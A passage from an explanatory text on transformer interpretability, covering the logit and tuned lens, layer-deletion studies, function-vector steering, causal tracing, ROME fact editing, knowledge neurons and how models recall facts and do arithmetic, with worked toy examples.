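| Attention | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.89 | 71% |
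| First feed-forward layer | (1, 1.5) | −0.39 | 40% |
| Second feed-forward layer | (3, 1) | 0.89 | 71% |

"Paris" is the top prediction at first, then "Rome" overtakes it, and "Paris" returns to the top in the last layer. An early reading can show a high probability based on very little evidence, because normalisation scales a short vector up to the standard size. This is why the first row has the highest probability even though the embedding contributes little.

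In the 2020 post, nostalgebraist read off the next-word guesses at each of the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2, using a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later guesses settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the top guess was first "million" and finally a comma, although the passage continues with "billion". The earliest layers often gave nonsense. The next layers gave words of the right kind, then better guesses, and by the middle layers the final prediction was usually among the top few candidates.

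Some completions appear much later. In the post's example, the text contains "when people say plasma" once and later breaks off after a second "when people say", which GPT-2 correctly continues with "plasma". At the last position, the lens ranked "plasma" low until the final few layers. At the position of the first "plasma", however, it still ranked that token unusually high deep into the network. The lens can show the word at the last position only after attention has copied it there.

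Readings from intermediate layers sometimes point to a different answer from the final one. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where a philosophy student gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the last one settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student wasn't sure how to draw a general conclusion from this, which is a reasonable concern about single readings.

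### Why the lens fails on some models

An intermediate vector may not use the same coordinates as the final one. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and compute exactly the same output, and the lens would then show gibberish. This is less likely because each layer adds to the stream, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and because training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. Ten changes of size 1 add a penalty of 10, while a single change of size 10 adds a penalty of 100.

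*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text in GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM 560M and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top token was often the input token itself in more than half the layers.

They also measured the lens's bias by comparing the average probability it gives each token over a large text with the average the model gives. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. The outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

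One cause is that the lens zero-ablates the remaining layers, which ignores anything they add on every prompt. Suppose the remaining layers of a two-word model always add (0, −2), where the coordinates are the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". The lens decodes an intermediate state of (1, 2) as "Rome", but the final state is (1, 0), so the model answers "Paris". The other cause is that the coordinates drift between layers. A few very large dimensions appear at some layers and not at others, and even without them the patterns of variation in the vectors change gradually with depth.

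### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects both problems with a learned matrix and a learned constant for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The constant $b_\ell$ stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Training starts with $A_\ell$ as the identity and $b_\ell$ as zero, which is the plain logit lens, and leaves the language model itself unchanged. It minimises

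$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{model}} \,\|\, p_{\text{lens},\ell}\big)\big]$$

Each lens is trained to match the model's own output distribution, including its mistakes, rather than the actual next word, so it isn't rewarded for predicting the text better than the model does. Belrose and colleagues trained each lens for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and a full set took under an hour on one eight-GPU machine.

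Belrose and colleagues found that the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens on every model family they compared, with up to 20 billion parameters, and far less bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B. It also gives a more sensible estimate of depth. They define an example's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing, the point Geva and colleagues call saturation. For Pythia-12B, they compared prediction depth with how late in training the model's answer to the example became fixed. Harder examples should be late on both measures. The tuned lens gave a positive correlation on all eleven tasks, from 0.16 to 0.66, and a higher one than the logit lens on eight. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 for the tuned lens and −0.34 for the logit lens, so using the logit lens can reverse the conclusion about which completions settle early.

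Predictions can become less accurate in later layers. When a prompt's worked examples contained wrong answers, accuracy in three models peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last.

### Does each layer refine a provisional prediction?

On the view called iterative inference, the residual stream always contains a provisional prediction and each layer improves it a little. Let $\mathcal{L}(h)$ be the loss when the final classifier reads the state $h$ directly. If each layer's addition is small, then

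$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_i) + \sum_{j \ge i} \Big\langle F_j(h_j),\ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j} \Big\rangle$$

A layer lowers the loss when its term in the sum is negative, meaning that its addition points against the gradient. In Pythia-6.9B, Belrose and colleagues found a negative cosine between the addition and the gradient at least 95% of the time for every layer. The cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. This is far larger than random vectors of the same length would give, but still small enough that most of what a layer writes does not directly improve the current guess. Later layers or later positions may use the rest.

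Removing layers tests the view that each one only refines the model's guess. If that is right, removing any one layer should do little damage. Belrose and colleagues skipped each of Pythia-6.9B's 32 layers in turn, and only skipping the first did noticeable damage. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original top-token accuracy. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and so was swapping the last two layers in some models.

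In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Because addition gives the same total in any order, a swap would change nothing if neither layer depended on the other's output. The small damage suggests that neighbouring middle layers depend on each other only weakly, at least for most tokens. But Lad and colleagues acknowledge that an average over a million tokens can hide the few for which one layer is indispensable. Deleting layers one at a time also triggers self-repair, so the fact that the model still works without any one layer does not show that it could do without several.

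### Four stages of inference

Because deleting some layers affects a model more than deleting others, Lad and colleagues proposed that layers at different depths do different kinds of work. They studied GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joining word fragments and nearby words | Heads attend mostly to close tokens, and attention outputs are at their largest |
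| Feature engineering | Building up meaning from context | Classifiers recover word meaning best in the middle layers, while the lens is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turning features into candidate tokens | Prediction neurons appear, and the lens's uncertainty falls |
| Residual sharpening | Removing what is no longer useful | Suppression neurons are at their densest, and feed-forward outputs grow |

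To explain a completion, it is most useful to know how attention and feed-forward layers divide the work. In layer 2 of Pythia-2.8B, for example, one attention head gathers a word that the tokenizer has split into four fragments, with the last fragment attending most strongly to the first. Towards the output, feed-forward layers play a larger role relative to attention. Prediction neurons peak at about 85% of the depth, and suppression neurons then take over, as Gurnee and colleagues had found. In some Pythia models, the next-token distribution becomes less certain at the very end.

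Lad and colleagues tested whether neurons combine their evidence by training classifiers that used prediction and suppression neurons to predict whether the next token ends in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and the best were more accurate than the model's top prediction. The comparison favors the classifiers, which were trained on that question and only had to answer yes or no.

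Evidence for the second stage is weaker. The classifiers for word meaning were tested on whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, and even at the best layers they were right only a little over 60% of the time on this two-way choice. The claim that meaning is present "but not yet used for prediction" rests on the logit lens, which is least reliable at early layers. High uncertainty there could also result from the lens failing to decode the layer.

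*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) reports a similar order in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. The vectors for an ambiguous word in two contexts differed most in the middle layers and then moved closer together again, while the next-token predictions differed most at the end. Copying a late vector from one context to the other still changed the output, so two late vectors can have high cosine similarity and still lead to different words. Some of the sentences don't test word sense, though. In "The bank of the river was muddy", the model processes "bank" before "river", so the vector at "bank" can't reflect "river".

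Larger recent models don't seem to spread their work more evenly across their layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) examined twelve models built on Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained to follow instructions or to reason at length. It found that models under-use their depth across sizes, training methods and tasks. It measured this with the logit lens and the cosine similarity of residual vectors, but notes that better-validated measures are needed.

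### Steering the output with a vector the lens can't read

All these readings assume that what matters for the completion shows up as vocabulary. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested the assumption with function vectors, directions that make a model perform a task when added to the residual stream. To extract one, Nadaf took the average residual vector over 15 prompts with worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples:

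$$\text{FV}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{with examples}}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h_\ell^{\text{without}}\big], \qquad h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\text{FV}_\ell$$

The study covered twelve tasks and six models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B). Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%. The lens counted as successful if its top ten tokens included the right one more than 10% of the time, measured at its best layer on the unsteered prompts.

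| | Steering succeeds | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lens succeeds | 58 | 3 |
| Lens fails | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected many cases in the top right cell, where the model holds the answer but a vector can't bring it out, and was surprised to find ten in the opposite cell. For capitals on the base Llama model, adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the lens never exceeded 5.6%. The vectors also decoded to junk such as "deo" and "aber", even for tasks where steering was over 90% accurate. Nadaf concludes that a function vector acts as an instruction for a computation that later layers carry out. That would make it similar to the "query" neurons in GPT-J, which matter because of what they activate rather than the tokens they promote.

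To check whether unfamiliar coordinates caused the gaps, Nadaf trained a correction for each layer. Of the 14 gaps under the plain lens, 13 remained. (The count is 14 here and 10 in the table, probably because the two analyses score a sentiment task differently.) Nadaf calls the correction a tuned lens, but it is much weaker than the one Belrose and colleagues proposed. It can rescale and shift each coordinate but can't mix them. For example, if a layer stored "Paris" and "Rome" in swapped positions, the correction couldn't swap them back, as a full matrix could. Nadaf also trained it to reproduce the final vector rather than the final prediction, and much of that vector has little to do with the answer.

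Nadaf trained a stronger decoder, a small nonlinear network that predicts the answer from the residual stream. Nadaf also trained a control network on shuffled answers, and counted a case as readable only if the first network beat the control by at least five percentage points. Five of the ten cases became readable with this decoder. For naming a word's first letter on the instruction-tuned Gemma, the network put the right letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the lens.

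Three of the five remaining cases involve the colours of objects. There are so few colour words that the control already scored between 88% and 99% on this task, which left almost no room to beat it by the five points the test required.

The scoring raises a bigger doubt. The lens's best reading for capitals came at layer 32, the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where the lens simply shows the model's own output and so can't have missed a hidden answer. After steering, the highest reading at any layer was still only 7.8%, although the steered model named the right capital most of the time. The likely reason is that the lens was scored on one particular token, whereas steering counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five. A completion such as "the city of Paris" would count as correct for steering but not for the lens. The 82-point gap is therefore not a reliable measure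 of hidden information, though it is still quite plausible that a vector can direct a completion without favouring the right words, and the junk tokens support this.

### Does a trained lens read the prediction or make it?

A lens with learned parameters has the opposite weakness, in that it may find an answer the model hasn't reached yet. Suppose an intermediate state records that a prompt is about France, and later layers look up the capital. The lens can learn that France usually leads to "Paris", and show "Paris" several layers before the lookup. Training the lens on the model's own output doesn't prevent this, since the model's final output is also "Paris".

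Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens at least relies on information that the model uses. They searched for directions $v$ in the residual stream with the greatest influence on the lens,

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(f(h)\,\|\,f(r(h, v))\big)\big]$$

where $f$ is the lens and $r(h, v)$ replaces the part of $h$ along $v$ with its average. They then ablated the same directions in the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the influence on the lens and the influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction mattered a great deal to the lens but little to the model. A lens that exploited coincidences the model ignores would have produced such directions.

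A second test, on Pythia-160M, checked whether replacing the values along the ten most influential directions with those from another text moved the lens output and the final output towards the same tokens. Agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer, and it increased with depth for both.

Neither test shows when the lookup happens. If we replace "France" with "Italy" in the intermediate state, both the lens and the model switch from "Paris" to "Rome", whether or not the state already contained the name of a city. The lens would therefore pass both tests even if it produced the city at an earlier layer than the model looks it up. Activation patching has the same limit. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third for the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. Copying that state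 into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied state was enough to produce "Paris", but the later layers still ran and could have computed the city from the country.

Ablating those later layers would help to separate the two possibilities. If "Paris" disappears from the output even though a trained lens already showed it at an earlier layer, the lens probably predicted the word before the model had settled on it. The plain logit lens has no learned parameters that could look up the answer, so when it shows "Paris" at a middle layer, that is better evidence that the state already favours the word than the same reading from a tuned lens. If the logit lens doesn't show "Paris" at that layer, that is much weaker evidence that the state doesn't yet favour it.

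## How does a model complete a sentence with a fact?

Copying one vector from the word "Tower" was enough to make a model answer "Paris", so that vector must carry something specific about the Eiffel Tower. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the same kind of copying to find out where in the network such information appears. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that starts from a damaged prompt. On "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it works as follows:

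1. Run the model normally, and record every internal vector and the probability of "Paris".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so it hides which landmark the prompt names, and "Paris" becomes much less likely.
3. Run the noisy prompt a third time, but put back the vector from the normal run at one position and one layer. Let the later layers recompute.
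4. Repeat step 3 for every position and layer.

The score of a position $i$ and layer $\ell$ is the probability that the restored vector brings back:

$$\text{recovery}_{i,\ell} = p_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - p_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Paris})$$

Meng and colleagues call this the indirect effect because it measures how much of the noise's damage passes through that vector. Unlike the indirect effect of an ablated component, it also includes the vector's direct contribution.

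In a trace from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the 48-layer version of GPT-2, Meng and colleagues measured an average drop of 18.6 percentage points. They discovered that restoring a single early vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring late vectors at the end of the prompt also recovered a lot, as expected, since the model computes its output from there.

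The team then restored only feed-forward outputs or only attention outputs. At the subject's last token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. Hase and colleagues note that in practice such traces restore several neighbouring layers together, so they identify a range of layers rather than a single layer.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues held the feed-forward outputs at "Tower" at their noisy values while restoring an earlier vector. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. A clean early vector helps only because the middle feed-forward layers process it. They concluded that these layers take in a representation of the subject and output what the model has memorised about it, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any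 middle feed-forward layer could hold any fact equally well.

### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

If a middle layer looks up facts about the Eiffel Tower, changing that lookup should change the model's answer. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from the same paper, does this by altering $W_{\text{out}}$, the second matrix of one feed-forward layer:

1. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "The Eiffel Tower", and average the layer's neuron activations at "Tower". The result is a key, $n_*$.
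2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that would make the model answer "Rome" if the layer produced it at "Tower". The search also penalises changes to how the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the tower stays a tower.
3. Change $W_{\text{out}}$ so that $n_*$ produces $v_*$, while disturbing the outputs for other activations as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

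$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} + \frac{C^{-1} n_*^\top\,(v_* - n_* W_{\text{out}})}{n_* C^{-1} n_*^\top}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which neurons tend to be active together. The correction is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

For example, a layer could have two neurons with value vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first coordinate stands for "Paris" and the second for "Rome", and $C$ could be the identity matrix. The Eiffel Tower produces activations of (2, 0) and the Colosseum (0, 2), so the layer outputs "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" for the Colosseum. To change the Eiffel Tower's output to (0, 2), ROME changes the first value vector from (1, 0) to (0, 1), which leaves the Colosseum's output the same. But the edit also affects a museum in Paris with activations of (1, 0.5). Its output changes from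 (1, 0.5) to (0, 1.5), so the layer now outputs "Rome" for the museum too.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset called CounterFact to detect such side effects. It contains 21,919 false statements to insert, with rewordings of each prompt and a list of similar subjects that the edit should not affect. An edit succeeds on the first two scores below if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one, and on similar subjects if the true answer remains more probable than the new one. The percentages come from 7,500 separate edits of GPT-2 XL.

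| Method | Edited prompt | Rewordings | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with small weight changes only | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method tested that did well in all three columns, and its results on GPT-J were similar. Its edits also affected text beyond the inserted sentence. After an edit that made medicine the field of the physicist Pierre Curie, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The scores don't show that the edits were weaker on rewordings, where the new answer led the old one by 62.7 percentage points, compared with 97.9 on the edited prompt.

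Meng and colleagues then tried the edit at different tokens and layers. It worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at around layer 18, close to where the tracing effect had peaked. They took this as confirmation that these layers store the fact.

### How "Paris" reaches the last position

The model has to predict the city at "of", several tokens after "Tower". In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced how information reaches the last position in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. Only attention moves information between positions, so they stopped the last position from attending to chosen words, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

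Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words, which express the relation ("is in the city of"), in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues used these and other experiments to describe recall in three steps.

**The feed-forward layers enrich the subject.** The logit lens shows this at the subject's last token. In layer 40 of GPT-2, for example, the vector for "Iron Man" decodes to "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". Enrichment is measured as the share of the vector's top 50 tokens that are among the less common words in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. This share was 4.1% for the average embedding of the subject's tokens and rose to nearly 50% in the upper layers. Setting ten consecutive early feed-forward layers to zero cut the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention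 layers cut it by less than 30%.

**The relation reaches the last position.** The vector at "of" encodes that the next word should be a city before information about the Eiffel Tower arrives there.

**Attention heads extract the attribute.** In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the model's final answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject vector, so attention was not just copying that vector's top token. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2, the weights of a single head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. Part of the fact therefore seems to be stored in attention weights, which ROME never changes.

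The 68.2% is a generous count because each prompt had 48 chances to pass, one per layer. The enrichment scores depend on the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers, but Geva and colleagues argue that this unreliability alone could not produce such a clear rise.

Direct logit attribution at "of" doesn't show the enrichment at "Tower". The feed-forward outputs that add "Paris" at "Tower" go into that position's residual stream, so they aren't terms in the sum at "of". The method instead attributes their effect to the attention heads that move the information to "of".

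### An answer made of partial answers

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined that sum head by head, mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They split each head's direct share by source word and compared the right answer with two kinds of wrong answer. For the Eiffel Tower, the right answer, "Paris", fits both the subject and the relation. Some wrong answers, such as "France" or "iron", are true of the subject but don't fit the relation. Others, such as "Rome" or "London", fit the relation but not the subject.

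They found four kinds of contribution at the last position. Subject heads attend to the subject and raise facts about it. Relation heads attend to the relation and raise many possible answers to it. Mixed heads attend to both, and feed-forward layers raise a broad range of answers that fit the relation. Invented logit shares for the running example show how these combine:

| Source | "Paris" | "France" | "Rome" |
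|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Feed-forward layers at "of" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The subject heads alone don't distinguish "Paris" from "France", and the relation heads alone don't distinguish "Paris" from "Rome", but the sum of their outputs clearly favours "Paris". Chughtai and colleagues call a prediction additive if several components independently raise the right answer but differ in which other answers they raise.

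A head counts as a subject head for a relation if, on average, the subject's words contribute more than ten times as much to its effect on the prediction as the relation's words do. Such heads keep raising the same facts about the subject when the question changes. For example, on "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one still raises "basketball". The outputs of relation heads hardly vary with the subject. Patching the strongest relation heads did not reduce performance on average, as one would expect if their outputs don't depend on the subject. Preliminary results suggest that this independence is weaker in larger models.

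A logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" would have hidden the relation heads, because they raise the logits of both cities. Chughtai and colleagues criticise earlier work on sentences with two names for a similar omission.

In both accounts, feed-forward layers first enrich the subject's representation, and attention then moves the result to the last position. The accounts differ over how the model picks "Paris" from everything it has stored about the Eiffel Tower. According to Geva and colleagues, the last position uses the relation as a query to extract the one attribute that fits. In the additive account, many heads each extract a particular kind of information, and the right answer scores highest because the subject and the relation both add to its score.

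The two papers' measurements are easier to reconcile than their descriptions. Geva and colleagues measured the output of a whole attention layer. If the three kinds of head in the table were in one layer, their combined output would be 5 for "Paris", 3 for "France" and 2 for "Rome". That layer would pass the extraction test, even though its subject heads scored the city no higher than the country. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the relation sometimes affects how strongly subject heads attend to the subject, so it can still guide extraction to some degree.

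The evidence for the additive account comes from direct shares measured on short, handwritten prompts. Splitting shares by source word would be less reliable in a long text.

### Do single neurons hold facts?

A few of the neurons in a model's feed-forward layers might hold a given fact. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an older model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. For each of 27,738 facts, such as the capital of Ireland, they wrote several differently worded prompts and scored every neuron with integrated gradients. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then discarded those that did not recur across most of the prompts, which they expected to reflect grammar or wording rather than the fact.

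About four neurons per fact remained. Setting their activations to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. When the team chose neurons by activation alone, setting the activations to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%, and doubling them also lowered it slightly. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none.

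The neurons were also more active on web texts that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin than on texts that mentioned only Ireland. Among texts with both names, those that stated that Dublin is Ireland's capital activated the neurons most, so the two names appearing together cannot fully explain the activity.

Dai and colleagues tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's embedding from these neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons matter, but the edits should arguably succeed more often if these neurons are where BERT stores the fact. When Meng and colleagues used the knowledge neurons method to edit GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases, only slightly above the 22.2%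 without any edit.

Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in the top layers, whereas the early site found by tracing is in the middle layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Dai and colleagues examined neurons at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, while the early site is at the subject.

### Knowledge or patterns of words?

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. It found one BERT neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". Both were about as localised as neurons for facts and lay in the same top layers.

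Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "those" less likely, along with words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". But it also made "scattered" less likely. Grammar allows "scattered" before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it more often comes before a plural. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Switching off the neurons also reversed few of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form, at most 5.2%.

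ROME's edits also often failed to carry over to other wordings of the same fact. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada, the model answered "Rome" on the edited prompt but still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. In larger sets of these tests, edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B succeeded on 96% to 100% of the original prompts but scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms.

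Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" instead of knowledge. The toothache example supports this conclusion, because the original model recommended a dentist under either name. The test of reversed statements is less decisive. Meng and colleagues had already observed that ROME's edits work in only one direction, but models trained on "A is B" also often fail to learn "B is A", a weakness known as the reversal curse. Chughtai and colleagues explain that training on "A is B" strengthens a path from A to B but not one from B to A. An edit that fails to reverse may therefore closely resemble the facts the model learned in training. Whether to call a one-way association "knowledge" depends partly on how the word is defined.

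Causal tracing results support the criticism of localisation. When Niu and colleagues repeated causal tracing on grammatical agreement, the separation between early feed-forward layers and late attention disappeared. It was also missing from the traces of many facts. They report that it was missing from average effects too, whereas Meng and colleagues had found a clear separation in their averages over 1,000 facts.

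### What a successful edit proves

Meng and colleagues also found that, on average over many facts, both tracing and editing work best near the middle layers. Hase and colleagues asked whether this match holds for each fact separately. If it does, and tracing places the Eiffel Tower fact in layer 6 and the Space Needle fact in layer 18, then an edit at layer 6 should work better for the Eiffel Tower fact than for the Space Needle fact.

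They tested 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Many facts peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that researchers usually edit. To measure an edit's success, they used the share of the possible improvement that it achieved, where $p$ and $p'$ are the new answer's probabilities before and after:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

At layer 6, the correlation between recovery under tracing and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where recovery was higher. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The table shows how much of the variation in ROME's success each piece of information predicts.

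| Used to predict edit success | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer was edited | 94.7% |
| Recovery under tracing | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Scores that close to the maximum leave little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But the high scores can't fully explain the result, which also held for other measures of success, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. Hase and colleagues also tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, with four editing methods. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, leaving much of it unexplained, yet tracing never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most closely linked to editing success when they trained the model to give the right answer despite the same noise that tracing uses, a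 task with little practical use.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers. This is possible because every layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 1 to the score of "Paris" at the position of "Tower", and layer 12 adds nothing. Tracing will identify layers 5, 6 and 7. If we edit layer 12 so that it adds −3 to "Paris" and 3 to "Rome", the model will answer "Rome", although layer 12 never stored the fact. We can even erase a fact without finding where it is stored, because an edit to another layer can cancel what the storing layers add.

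Hase and colleagues see a problem with this explanation because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the stream. But Lad and colleagues found that swapping neighbouring middle layers does only limited damage, which makes it less surprising that an edit works at many depths.

Tracing finds the vectors that carry a fact while the model is running, whereas editing finds weights that can change the output. A successful edit proves that the chosen layer can control the answer. If the edit doesn't change answers about similar subjects, it also proves that the layer's activations distinguish the Eiffel Tower from other landmarks. It doesn't prove that the layer held the original fact, or that other layers didn't. To support that claim, edits to the same fact would at least have to work better at that layer than at others, and tracing failed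 to predict which layers work best. Tracing is better at finding the right token than the right layer, since edits work best on average at the subject's last token.

### Newer models and connected facts

These experiments used models from 2018 to 2023, and newer families may store facts elsewhere. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares interventions on attention and feed-forward layers across several families. It confirms that early feed-forward layers play a key role in GPT-type models, but finds that facts in Qwen-based models are more concentrated in attention. Qwen models differ from older GPT models in both their gated feed-forward layers and their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate a cause. A current model may therefore lack the early site at "Tower", and finding out requires tracing that model. Editing a feed-forward layer might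 still work on Qwen, for the reason Hase and colleagues give, but its success would be especially misleading about where the fact was stored.

*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for knowledge neurons to knowledge that involves images. It scores a set of neurons by how much suppressing them weakens the target fact and how well it preserves other facts. Suppressing the neurons found by an earlier method preserved other facts best but weakened the target less, which suggests that those neurons had no strong connection to any particular fact. Preserving other facts is therefore not enough to show that a method has found the right neurons.

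Facts also depend on one another. If the Eiffel Tower were in Rome, it would be in Italy, and the nearest river would be the Tiber. Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which edits passed about 90% of tests with reworded prompts but only about 50% of tests that required a further inference. In one such test, an edit changes a person's university from Trinity College to Harvard, and the model should then predict that the person studied in Boston instead of Dublin.

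ROME searches for an output vector that makes the model complete a prompt about the tower's city with "Rome". The search does not require the same vector to produce "Italy" when the prompt is about the country, which may explain part of this gap. On the three-step account, the vector at "Tower" contains many attributes, so an edit could replace "Paris" and leave "France" in place.

Yang and colleagues' 2025 work on editing multi-step facts suggests another possible cause. In GPT-J, "query" neurons in the middle layers activate later "value" neurons that raise the answer's probability. An edit that makes "Rome" the likely next word might not activate the neurons used to retrieve Rome's country.

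## How does a model complete text when the answer must be worked out?

A model can memorise that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but to add every pair of numbers with a sum below 1,000 from memory, it would have to store about half a million answers. Other completions depend on the structure of the sentence, such as whether "is" or "are" follows "The keys to the cabinet". In arithmetic, attention mainly copies the numbers to the last position, and feed-forward layers turn them into an answer. Attention and feed-forward layers have the same roles in some grammatical choices, while other choices seem to depend mostly on attention.

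### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four models, including Llama-3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 has a single token for each number up to 1,000, so it must predict the whole answer in one step. The team replaced one component's output at a time with its output on an unrelated problem, such as "21 + 17 =". Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied one of the numbers or the operator to the last position. The middle and late feed-forward layers strongly affected the model's answer at that position. A linear classifier could read the answer from the residual stream only at the last position, starting at layer 16.

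In these later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the performance. Many of them have simple activation patterns. One neuron in layer 24 is very active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and its value vector raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, such as whether a number is even, or to a pattern of digits. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection a "bag of heuristics" because each neuron's rule narrows down the answer without determining it.

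Three invented neurons show how such rules can produce 36 + 59 = 95. The table gives their contributions to the logits of four candidates.

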